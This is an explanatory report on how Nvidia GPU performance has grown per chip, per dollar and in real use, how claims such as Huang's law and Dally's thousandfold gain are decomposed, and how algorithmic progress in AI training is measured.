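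When a model has the required pattern of zeros, the chip skips half the multiplications, but Nvidia's sparse ratings still count them. The H100's rating of 4,000 TFLOP/s therefore corresponds to 2,000 TFLOP/s of arithmetic that the chip performs. Engineers call the lower figure "dense" performance, and it is the most a developer can get from a model without those zeros.

### Larger chips, paired chips and more power

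Nvidia's largest chips grew from 551 mm² in the K40 to 815 mm² in the V100, then stayed about that size, at 826 mm² in the A100 and 814 mm² in the H100. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto one small field of the wafer at a time. A single chip can be no larger than that field, whose size is called the reticle limit.

With its Blackwell generation in 2024, Nvidia began to join two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, into one GPU. Each die in the B200 is about as large as the reticle limit allows. Nvidia had put several dies on one board before, in products such as the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a relatively slow switch connected them. Blackwell uses a custom link between the dies. Dally said in his lecture that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by calling the pair one GPU. The second die doubles the area, but also the amount of silicon Nvidia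 has to manufacture and power.

Power limits how many transistors can switch at once, especially since Dennard scaling ended, though it is not a separate factor in the decomposition. The K40 is rated at 235 watts, the H100 at 700 and the B300, an updated Blackwell GPU, at 1,100. If the K20X drew as much power as the K40, performance per watt rose about 340-fold from the K20X to the H100, and the remaining factor of three came from using more power.

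### Generation by generation in one format

Using a single number format throughout the decomposition removes the effects of changes in format and sparsity. The H100's dense FP16 speed is about 1,000 TFLOP/s, and Dally's earlier slides for the ACM list 312 TFLOP/s for the A100.

The calculation below assumes that each B200 die is as large as the A100, because Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* gives the B200's transistor count, 208 billion, but not its area. It also assumes that the B200 is as fast as the B300, and estimates FP16 speed as half the 4,500 TFLOP/s that Del Sozzo and colleagues report for the B300 at FP8.

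| Step | Format | Speed | Density | Area | FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 to P100 | FP32 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| P100 to V100 | FP16 | 5.9 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| V100 to A100 | Dense FP16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| A100 to H100 | Dense FP16 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| H100 to B200 | Dense FP16 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| A100 to B200 | Dense FP16 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

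FLOP/s per transistor rose in only two of the five generations, first with the introduction of tensor cores and then with the H100. Wccftech attributes the H100's gain to tensor cores that do twice as much work per clock cycle and to a 30% higher clock speed. In the other three generations, speed grew slightly more slowly than the number of transistors. Designers also used transistors for things that don't raise peak FP16 speed. The A100 has nearly seven times as much of one kind of on-chip memory as the V100, and Blackwell's main arithmetic addition was support for 4-bit numbers.

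From the A100 to the B200, transistor density, area and FLOP/s per transistor each account for about a third of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the growth therefore came from having more transistors, whereas in the K20X comparison nearly two thirds came from FLOP/s per transistor.

### Dally's account of the thousandfold gain

Dally divides the gain from the K20X to the H100 into four factors: about 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 2.5 from the manufacturing process and 2 from sparsity. Multiplied together, they give 1,000.

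The speedup from the K20X to the H100 can also be broken down by the H100's rated speeds in different modes. Its ordinary cores reach about 67 TFLOP/s in FP32, 17 times the K20X's speed. Switching those cores to FP16 doubles the rate. Using tensor cores instead multiplies the FP16 rate by about 7.5, switching to FP8 doubles it again, and sparsity doubles it once more.

| Source of gain | Dally | Rated speeds |
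|---|---|---|
| Process (Dally) or ordinary FP32 speed (ratings) | 2.5 | 17 |
| Shorter formats | 16 | 4 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 1,020 |

The totals agree, but the two breakdowns divide the gain differently. Dally credits each halving of the number of bits with a fourfold gain because, as he explained in 2026, the energy of a multiplication falls by about that much, although the rated speed only doubles. The breakdown by rated speeds includes in its first row everything that made ordinary FP32 arithmetic faster, including extra transistors, higher clock speeds and higher power.

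If all of Dally's factors are energy savings, together they would make the H100 1,000 times as fast at the same power. Since it uses about three times the power, it should be about 3,000 times as fast, not 1,000. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the savings overlap. By the energy figures on Dally's slides, going from single FP32 instructions to FP16 tensor cores cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 16, but his separate factors for that change, 4 and 12.5, multiply to 50. His breakdown is a reasonable guide to which changes mattered, but the exact numbers depend on how he assigned the shared savings.

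In his 2026 lecture, Dally extended the comparison to Blackwell and claimed a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He attributed a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to the process, 2 to sparsity and 2 to the second die. Complex instructions would have to supply the remaining factor of about 13, close to his earlier figure of 12.5. Starting from about 4 TFLOP/s, a 5,000-fold gain gives about 20,000 TFLOP/s, which counts 4-bit operations and includes the multiplications skipped through sparsity. Dally said the gain was really 2,500-fold, because the new GPU has two dies.

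### Huang's law and what the process factor measures

At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2018, Jensen Huang said that the company's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules by a factor of 25 in five years, while Moore's law gave only a factor of ten, and he spoke of "a new law". Tekla Perry of *IEEE Spectrum* then named the trend Huang's law, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of chips. Huang's factor of ten again relied on the 18-month doubling that Moore disowned. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7 in five years.

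The name became associated with AI in 2020, when Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that AI chips more than double in performance every two years. Dally had given him figures showing a much faster rate, a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or a doubling about every 11 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such figures mix number formats and so inflate the rate of progress.

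Joel Hruska of *ExtremeTech* raised a more basic objection in 2020, that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law. Dally attributes a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold gain to the manufacturing process, which seems to answer this objection. The Chip Letter describes the process as contributing only 1/40 of the gain, but on a logarithmic scale its share is 13%. The decomposition at the start of this section puts the share of density at 29%, more than twice as much.

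The two figures measure different things. Dally's 2023 slides do not define the process factor, but in 2026 he said he had calculated the newer factor of 3 from performance per watt. He added that the metal pitch, the spacing between a chip's wires, had shrunk by a little less than a factor of 3 from Kepler, the K20X's generation, to Blackwell. A threefold reduction in length corresponds to a ninefold gain in density, which is close to the tenfold rise from the K40 to the B200 under the assumptions above.

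Performance per watt is a sensible way for a designer with a fixed power budget to judge how much a new process will help, but it does not show what Nvidia could have built without the new process. At the K20X's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,200 mm², more than seven times the actual chip's area and far beyond the reticle limit. A chip of the H100's size at the old density would have 10.5 billion transistors. Even if each transistor did as much arithmetic as one in the real H100, the chip would reach only about 520 TFLOP/s instead of 4,000.

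Hruska was therefore right that the gains depend on Moore's law. Shorter formats and tensor cores reduce the resources each operation needs, but the chip still needs more arithmetic circuits to do more operations per second, and Nvidia builds them from the extra transistors that higher density provides. But density alone would have increased speed much less. If FLOP/s per transistor had stayed at the K20X's level, the H100's 80 billion transistors would deliver about 44 TFLOP/s.

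*Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes Moore's law as an observation that performance should double every two years. By that definition, the law appears to have failed almost completely, because improvements in the manufacturing process contributed only a factor of 2.5 in a decade. But Moore was describing the number of components, which rose more than elevenfold from the K20X to the H100.

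### Which gains can continue

Some of these gains are nearly exhausted. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that such improvements could continue. Dally is more optimistic, and said in 2026 that designers could go well below four bits and that some coding methods use less than one bit per symbol on average. Such codes would reduce the memory and bandwidth needed to store and move numbers, but a chip would probably have to decode them before doing arithmetic, so they might not speed up the multiplication itself.

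A number format can also improve without using fewer bits. Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which store only a sign and an exponent with a fractional part. A chip multiplies two of them by adding their exponents, which takes a much simpler circuit. Their worst rounding error at four bits is 9%, compared with 13% for an ordinary floating-point format. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first. However, it can sort thousands of products into a few groups, add up each group and convert only the totals. Dally acknowledged that the format has had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

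Dally put the overhead of tensor cores in current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy. Sparsity offers more room for improvement in principle. Keeping one weight in four instead of two would double the rated speed again, and Dally's 2023 slides also list skipping zeros in the values that pass between a model's layers. But a model has to remain accurate with that many zeros, and even the existing two-in-four pattern helps only developers who prune their models.

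Nvidia can add more dies to a package, but each one adds to the cost of silicon and the demand for power.

The remaining opportunities are mostly in energy efficiency. Reading a word from a memory spread across the whole chip takes about ten times as much energy as reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, so ordering the work better can save energy without changing the transistors. An experimental Nvidia chip for running models reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while the H100's rating works out to 5.7 trillion. The comparison favors the experimental chip, which measures 0.153 mm², uses 4-bit numbers and reached that figure at a very low voltage.

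NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes Dally as saying that semiconductor scaling now brings diminishing returns and that more of the gains come from architecture. When an audience member doubted that better number formats could sustain the past rate of progress, Dally replied that moving from FP32 to FP16 had been easy and moving beyond FP4 would be harder. He still saw room for several doublings if Nvidia could double performance with each generation. Nvidia introduced a major new data-centre design about every two years from Kepler in 2012 to Blackwell in 2024. At that interval, one doubling per generation would make GPUs 64 times as fast in 12 years, compared with the 5,000 times that Dally claimed for the last 12.

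## How fast GPUs have improved per chip, per dollar and in real use

Nvidia's comparisons use a handful of flagship GPUs, so the growth rate they show depends heavily on which chips the company picks. To avoid this, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of all 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Most of the figures come from Nvidia's documents, but Nvidia has published less about its latest chips, so the researchers filled the gaps from online databases or worked out the missing values.

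### Peak speed per chip

For each specification, the researchers fitted an exponential curve:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is a specification such as FP16 speed, t is the year, and α and β are constants. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary linear regression can estimate. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β. For FP16 speed, the slope is about 0.484, which gives growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years.

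| Specification | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, years | Growth per year, top GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 | 57.8% |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many FP64 cores | 40.1% | 2.05 | 41.2% |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few FP64 cores | 20.1% | 3.79 | – |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% |
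| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a GPU's memory and the chip. The last column covers only the fastest GPU of each year. These top GPUs improved slightly faster, but their prices also rose faster.

FP64 matters mainly for scientific computing, and Nvidia has been devoting less and less of its chips to it. Nvidia's FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at FP64. The past doubling time of about two years is therefore of little use for predicting future FP64 speeds.

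These are peak figures without sparsity. Counting sparsity would shorten the doubling times to 1.27 years for FP16 and 1.46 for FP32. Nvidia also calculates peak speed at the boost clock, which a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot.

The FP16 trend also includes two jumps that Nvidia cannot repeat, from introducing FP16 circuits and then tensor cores. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the earlier ones. They then switched to tensor-core speeds from 2017. Their defence of using FP32 speeds is reasonable, because software on the older GPUs had to handle 16-bit numbers with 32-bit circuits and so ran no faster than FP32 speed.

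The FP32 trend has a similar jump in 2020, when tensor cores began to accept 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32. A tensor core rounds these numbers to roughly FP16's precision before multiplying them, so the later FP32 speeds are for less precise arithmetic than the earlier ones.

### Why other estimates differ

Huang's law gives the fastest rate, although it has never had an agreed value. Epoch AI, in an earlier study of GPU prices, took it to mean Huang's original 25-fold gain in five years, or 90% a year. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 runs from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 in 2024. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this implies growth of 138% a year, or a doubling about every ten months.

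The P100's speed is for FP16, while the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s is for FP4 with sparsity. Dividing the B200's figure by four for the shorter format and by two for sparsity gives 2,500 TFLOP/s, which is 132 times the P100's speed and corresponds to growth of 84% a year. Mixing formats therefore explains most of the gap between 138% and 62%. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of years, since the comparison starts one year before tensor cores were introduced and ends with the two-die B200.

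Two Epoch AI studies, from 2023 and 2024, found much slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32. One reason is the choice of chips. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices from several manufacturers. Its hardware database includes chips that developers used to train notable AI models and others that Epoch AI considers clearly made for machine learning. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used chips too much weight. Their own regression has the same problem, though milder, because it counts a little-known variant of a GPU as much as a best-selling one.

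Estimates of GPU improvement also depend on how they treat tensor cores. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for tensor cores and ordinary cores, so neither trend includes the jump in speed from one to the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that both kinds of core get 30% faster every year and that tensor cores are always five times as fast as ordinary ones. Each separate trend would grow 30% a year, but a series that switches from ordinary cores to tensor cores during a ten-year period would rise 69-fold, or 53% a year.

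Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because the two kinds of core compete for space on the same chip. A single series better measures what developers gained over the period, since those who trained AI models did move their work to tensor cores, but separate trends are safer for forecasting.

Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues found even slower growth, 23% a year, in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), a study of AI and productivity. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the study used TechPowerUp's database, which covers laptop and desktop GPUs as well as data-centre ones and mostly lists the speed of ordinary cores. The 23% figure is for FP32 and leaves out tensor cores. It describes the GPU market as a whole fairly well, but is a poor guide to the chips that AI companies buy.

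| Estimate | What it counts | Speed per chip, growth per year | Speed per dollar, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, 2024 version | Five Nvidia GPUs or designs, lowest available precision, sparsity | 138% | – |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, tensor cores from 2017 | 62% | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | The same GPUs, tensor cores from 2020 | 51% | 31% |
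| Epoch AI 2023 and 2024, FP16 | About 170 devices, tensor cores separate | 36% | 30% |
| Epoch AI 2023 and 2024, FP32 | The same devices | 28% | 30% |
| Epoch AI, earlier study, FP32 | 470 AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs, 2006–2021 | 35% | 33% |
| Baily and colleagues, FP32 | All classes of Nvidia and AMD GPU, no tensor cores | 23% | 24–32% |

The last row gives a range because the published figures can be read in two ways. Baily and colleagues report that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year, which means a dollar bought 32% more speed each year. But they also report that average speed rose by 23% a year and average price fell by 1%, which means a dollar bought only 24% more.

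The FP32 estimates range from 23% to 51% per chip, but only from 24% to 33% per dollar. Data-centre GPUs improved faster than other GPUs partly because Nvidia made them larger and more expensive, and dividing by price removes that part of the gain.

### Performance per dollar

FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41% a year in the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, or doubled about every two years. With sparsity, it grew by 50% a year, or doubled every 1.7 years. FP16 speed alone doubled every 1.43 years, but prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar took two years to double.

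The price data are the weakest part of this estimate. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top GPUs, and large buyers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the price analysis because they had no price for them. They also did not adjust prices for inflation.

The earlier Epoch AI study covered many more GPUs, though mostly in FP32, and found a doubling time of 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs in the study that AI researchers had used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had become more willing to pay for good GPUs, which would make the chips in the sample improve faster than the technology did. The same bias could affect any series based on the GPUs AI developers use.

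Neither study shows what buyers actually got for their money, because a GPU that sold a million units counts the same as one that sold a thousand. Epoch AI has since built a series that weights each chip by its sales. For each quarter Q, it adds up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divides by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

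The sums cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export controls also use, is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in FP16 and twice as many in FP8, so its TPP is 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second in both formats. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels the gain from switching to a shorter format.

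Halving the number of bits does not always exactly double the speed. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 but 14,000 in FP4, roughly three times as many. Its score, which is speed multiplied by bit length, is therefore 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second in FP8 and 56,000 trillion in FP4. US export rules use the highest score. Epoch AI seems to do the same, since it puts the GB300, a closely related product, at roughly 200 times the P100. The P100 scores 339 trillion, so the B300's score is 165 times as high in FP4 but only 106 times as high in FP8.

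The choice affects the long-run trend. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, a doubling every 1.7 years. Using the B300's FP8 score instead gives about a 19-fold gain, a doubling every 2.1 years.

Since 2023, performance per dollar in the sales-weighted series has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), so the data are compatible with a two-year doubling. Without the inflation correction, growth was 45% a year, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period.

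The growth was far from steady. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, shows performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, along with the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
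| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar barely rose for a year and a half, then more than doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Part of this pattern comes from Epoch AI's method, which gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period. The average therefore changes mainly when buyers switch chips, and it would not reflect a price cut on any chip other than those two.

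The three-year average is also a weak basis for a trend because the period includes only one change of generation. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year, nine percentage points below the fitted rate. If the series had stopped in mid-2024, the fitted rate would have been 6%.

During this period, Google and Amazon used their TPU and Trainium chips themselves or rented them out instead of selling them. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's profit. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI acknowledges that this comparison favors the TPU, since an outside buyer would probably have to pay more.

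Including the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 raises the average by 20% in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 7% in the last. Other TPUs are in the calculation either way, because Epoch AI's published table combines them with other makers' chips. Nvidia accounts for most of the spending, so TPU pricing has a limited effect on the overall trend, but it matters a great deal when comparing individual chips.

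All these series use the price of the chip or the module that carries it. A company building a data centre also pays for servers, networking, buildings and electricity, and these costs may not fall at the same rate.

### Why arithmetic units wait for data

FP16 speed has grown by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by only 23%, so it has become harder to keep the arithmetic circuits supplied with data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of FP16 speed to bandwidth has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, software has to do about 17 times as much arithmetic on each byte it fetches as it did ten years earlier, or some of the circuits will sit idle.

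Bandwidth would have fallen further behind without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the GPU. Nvidia first used it in a data-centre GPU in 2016, with the P100. One version of the P100 could move 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as the best GPU of the previous generation. But HBM is expensive, and over the whole period bandwidth per dollar rose by less than 8% a year, doubling about every nine years.

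To illustrate the gap, suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 and a memory bandwidth of 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, close to an H100. It must do about 333 operations for every byte it moves to keep its circuits busy. Suppose it has two tasks, first multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, then multiplying one such matrix by a single column of 10,000 numbers. Each FP16 number takes up two bytes.

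| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × single column |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Bytes moved | 6 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Time for arithmetic | 2 ms | 0.0002 ms |
| Time for moving data | 0.2 ms | 0.067 ms |
| Highest possible utilisation | 100% | 0.3% |

If a chip moves data and calculates at the same time, the slower activity sets the total time. Doubling the chip's peak calculation speed could therefore halve the time for a task limited by calculation, but a task limited by data movement would speed up only with faster memory.

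Training resembles the first task, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and can use each weight many times. Generating an answer for one user resembles the second, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read every active weight from memory for each token.

Operators get around this by batching requests from many users, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In the example, the arithmetic takes as long as the data movement when the chip handles about 360 requests together. Shorter number formats also help, because the same number of bytes holds four times as many numbers in FP4 as in FP16.

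But a large batch has to fit in memory. While a model works on a long text, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already read. Each user needs a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data that must be read per user. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that long conversations strain HBM capacity and force operators to move caches to slower memory.

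Engineers usually explain slow workloads with the roofline model, in which the limit is either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a chip running AI agents can make poor use of both because it runs out of memory capacity first. Faster arithmetic, or faster memory of the same size, would then not help much.

Nvidia's H200 improves on the H100 in a way that peak FLOP/s does not capture. According to the think tank IFP, it has the same logic die, and so the same arithmetic circuits, but six stacks of newer high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of five. It performs better at inference, the running of a trained model.

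For training, the gap between peak and real speed is moderate. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% utilisation for language models, so two developers with identical chips could differ threefold in real speed. At the FP16 trend's pace, a threefold gain takes about 2.3 years.

Falling utilisation could cancel some of the growth in peak speed. Even in the extreme case where typical utilisation fell from the top of that range to the bottom over ten years, real training speed per GPU would have grown by about 45% a year instead of 62%, still doubling in less than two years. The faster growth in peak FP16 speed therefore probably carries over to real training, at least where developers use the format that the trend assumes.

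### Inference capacity in 2026

For inference with long contexts, peak FLOP/s recently understated the improvement. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026, reported that the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold over one year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and often build up a very long context.

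The comparison uses an index that Li designed to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

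From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, total inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while total peak arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Inference capacity per unit of peak arithmetic therefore rose by about 77%. Both totals rise when companies buy more chips, but that increase largely cancels in their ratio.

Most of that gain came from Blackwell, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of the estimated inference capacity but only 50% of peak computing power. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. Its peak FP8 computing power is only about 2.25 times as high, if the GB300 matches the B300 and the H200 matches the H100.

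Capacity grew this fast even though memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, partly because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory and only the rest can hold caches. Suppose a GPU has to store 60 gigabytes of weights and each request needs a 10-gigabyte cache. The 94-gigabyte version of the H100 has room for three requests, while a B300 with 270 gigabytes has room for 21, which is seven times as many requests with less than three times the memory. Faster links between chips and support for shorter number formats also increase capacity.

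The eightfold figure comes from a model of the hardware, so it measures potential performance without accounting for software quality. When Epoch AI checked the result with a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. The ratio is still eight if the older H200 also falls short by half, but it is smaller if the H200's software is more mature and gets the chip closer to its potential.

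The result also depends on the workload. SemiAnalysis notes that tests with single requests of fixed length mostly reflect the basic performance of the chip and its low-level software, so the long caches that favour Blackwell would matter much less in those tests. A long-context workload is still a defensible choice, because Epoch AI expects demand for long-context work in particular to exceed computing capacity if current trends continue.

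Epoch AI does not expect inference capacity to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total cannot keep up its growth rate if additions grow more slowly. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI's model gives a gain of about 2.2 times for the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200.

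### GPUs against a two-year doubling

The two-year doubling of Moore's law is also a common standard for speed and price. Whether GPUs have beaten it depends on the measure.

| Measure | Doubling time, years | Compared with two years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed per chip | 1.43 | Faster |
| FP16 speed per watt, top GPUs | 1.57 | Faster |
| FP32 speed per chip | 1.67 | Faster |
| Bit-operations per dollar, sales-weighted, since 2023 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) | Probably faster |
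| FP16 speed per dollar | 2.0 | About the same |
| FP64 speed per chip | 2.05 to 3.79 | Slower |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 2.5 | Slower |
| Memory size per chip | 3.29 | Slower |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 3.41 | Slower |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 9 | Much slower |

The sales-weighted series starts only in 2023. The other series in the table, from Del Sozzo and colleagues, cover about 18 years, including the arrival of tensor cores.

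Even the lead in FP16 speed per chip depends partly on counting two dies as one chip. The V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, reached 125 TFLOP/s in 2017. The B300 reached about 2,250 in 2025, if its FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed. That is an 18-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 1.9 years. But the B300 has two dies and the V100 had one, so FP16 speed per die doubled only about every two and a half years.

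Developers who can use lower-precision number formats have done much better. The B300 reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, 112 times the V100's FP16 speed, which works out to a doubling every 14 months. How far GPUs have recently outpaced a two-year doubling, from hardly at all to a wide margin, therefore depends on how much of a developer's work can run in four bits.

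## Algorithmic progress: definition, methods and estimates

Faster and cheaper chips let a developer buy more computation. Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given result, and estimates of its pace range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. Some of this spread comes from real differences between tasks and periods, but much of it comes from how researchers measure progress.

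### The compute-equivalent gain as a shift in a curve

Let P_A(C) and P_B(C) be the performance that methods A and B reach with training compute C. The compute-equivalent gain from switching to B is the f(C) that satisfies

P_B(C / f(C)) = P_A(C)

Each method has a rising curve on a graph of capability against compute, with compute in powers of ten. A better method's curve lies further to the left because it reaches the same capability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the two curves is log f(C). The gain is constant if the curves are parallel. It grows with compute if B's curve is steeper, as Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments on language models.

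The vertical distance between the curves is the extra capability that B gives for the same compute. Converting this into a horizontal distance requires the slope of the curve. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to method A's score, and B scores 7 points higher than A for the same compute. A would need 10^0.7, or about 5 times, as much compute to match B's score. But if ten times the compute adds only 5 points, A would need 10^1.4, or about 25 times, as much. Several disputes over the rate of algorithmic progress are disputes over this slope.

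### A fixed target: AlexNet-level accuracy

Hernandez and Brown avoided the slope in 2020 by measuring the horizontal distance directly. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained newer designs until each one matched that accuracy, and calculated the compute:

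compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. A new design can save compute by learning in fewer epochs or by doing less arithmetic in each.

| Design | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
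| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic per epoch as AlexNet, but only an eleventh as many epochs. EfficientNet, from 2019, brought the total reduction in compute to a factor of 44 in seven years. The compute requirement halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives a factor of 11 over the same period.

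The result depends on details of training that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a saving of 30×. They also changed the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to the newer designs during training. Before the change, many reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the adjustments tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

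The choice of target can matter more than any of this. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right:

| Target accuracy | Halving time, months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

An old design can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute than a newer one, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which makes the newer design's saving look enormous. Hernandez and Brown had checked for this with one harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 design called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. But in machine translation they found a saving of 61× in three years, or a halving every six months. Their 16-month estimate is good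 for one task at one level of accuracy, but it doesn't generalize well to the rest of AI.

### Scaling laws with a term for time

Few published models reach exactly the same score, so comparing only those that do leaves most of the data unused. Researchers can include the rest by using a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources its developers used. Adding the year of publication to the equation lets researchers estimate how much performance improves over time when the resources stay the same.

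Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such an equation to more than a hundred image classifiers:

accuracy ≈ σ(c) × σ(d)

c = α₀ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term d has the same form as c, with the number of training images in place of compute. Both a later year and more compute raise c, so the equation gives an exchange rate between them. The compute needed for a fixed c halves every

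log 2 × α_compute / α_year years

This comes to about eight months with the fitted values of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamplings of their data, which gave an average of nine months and a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear evidence that newer algorithms also reduced the number of training images needed.

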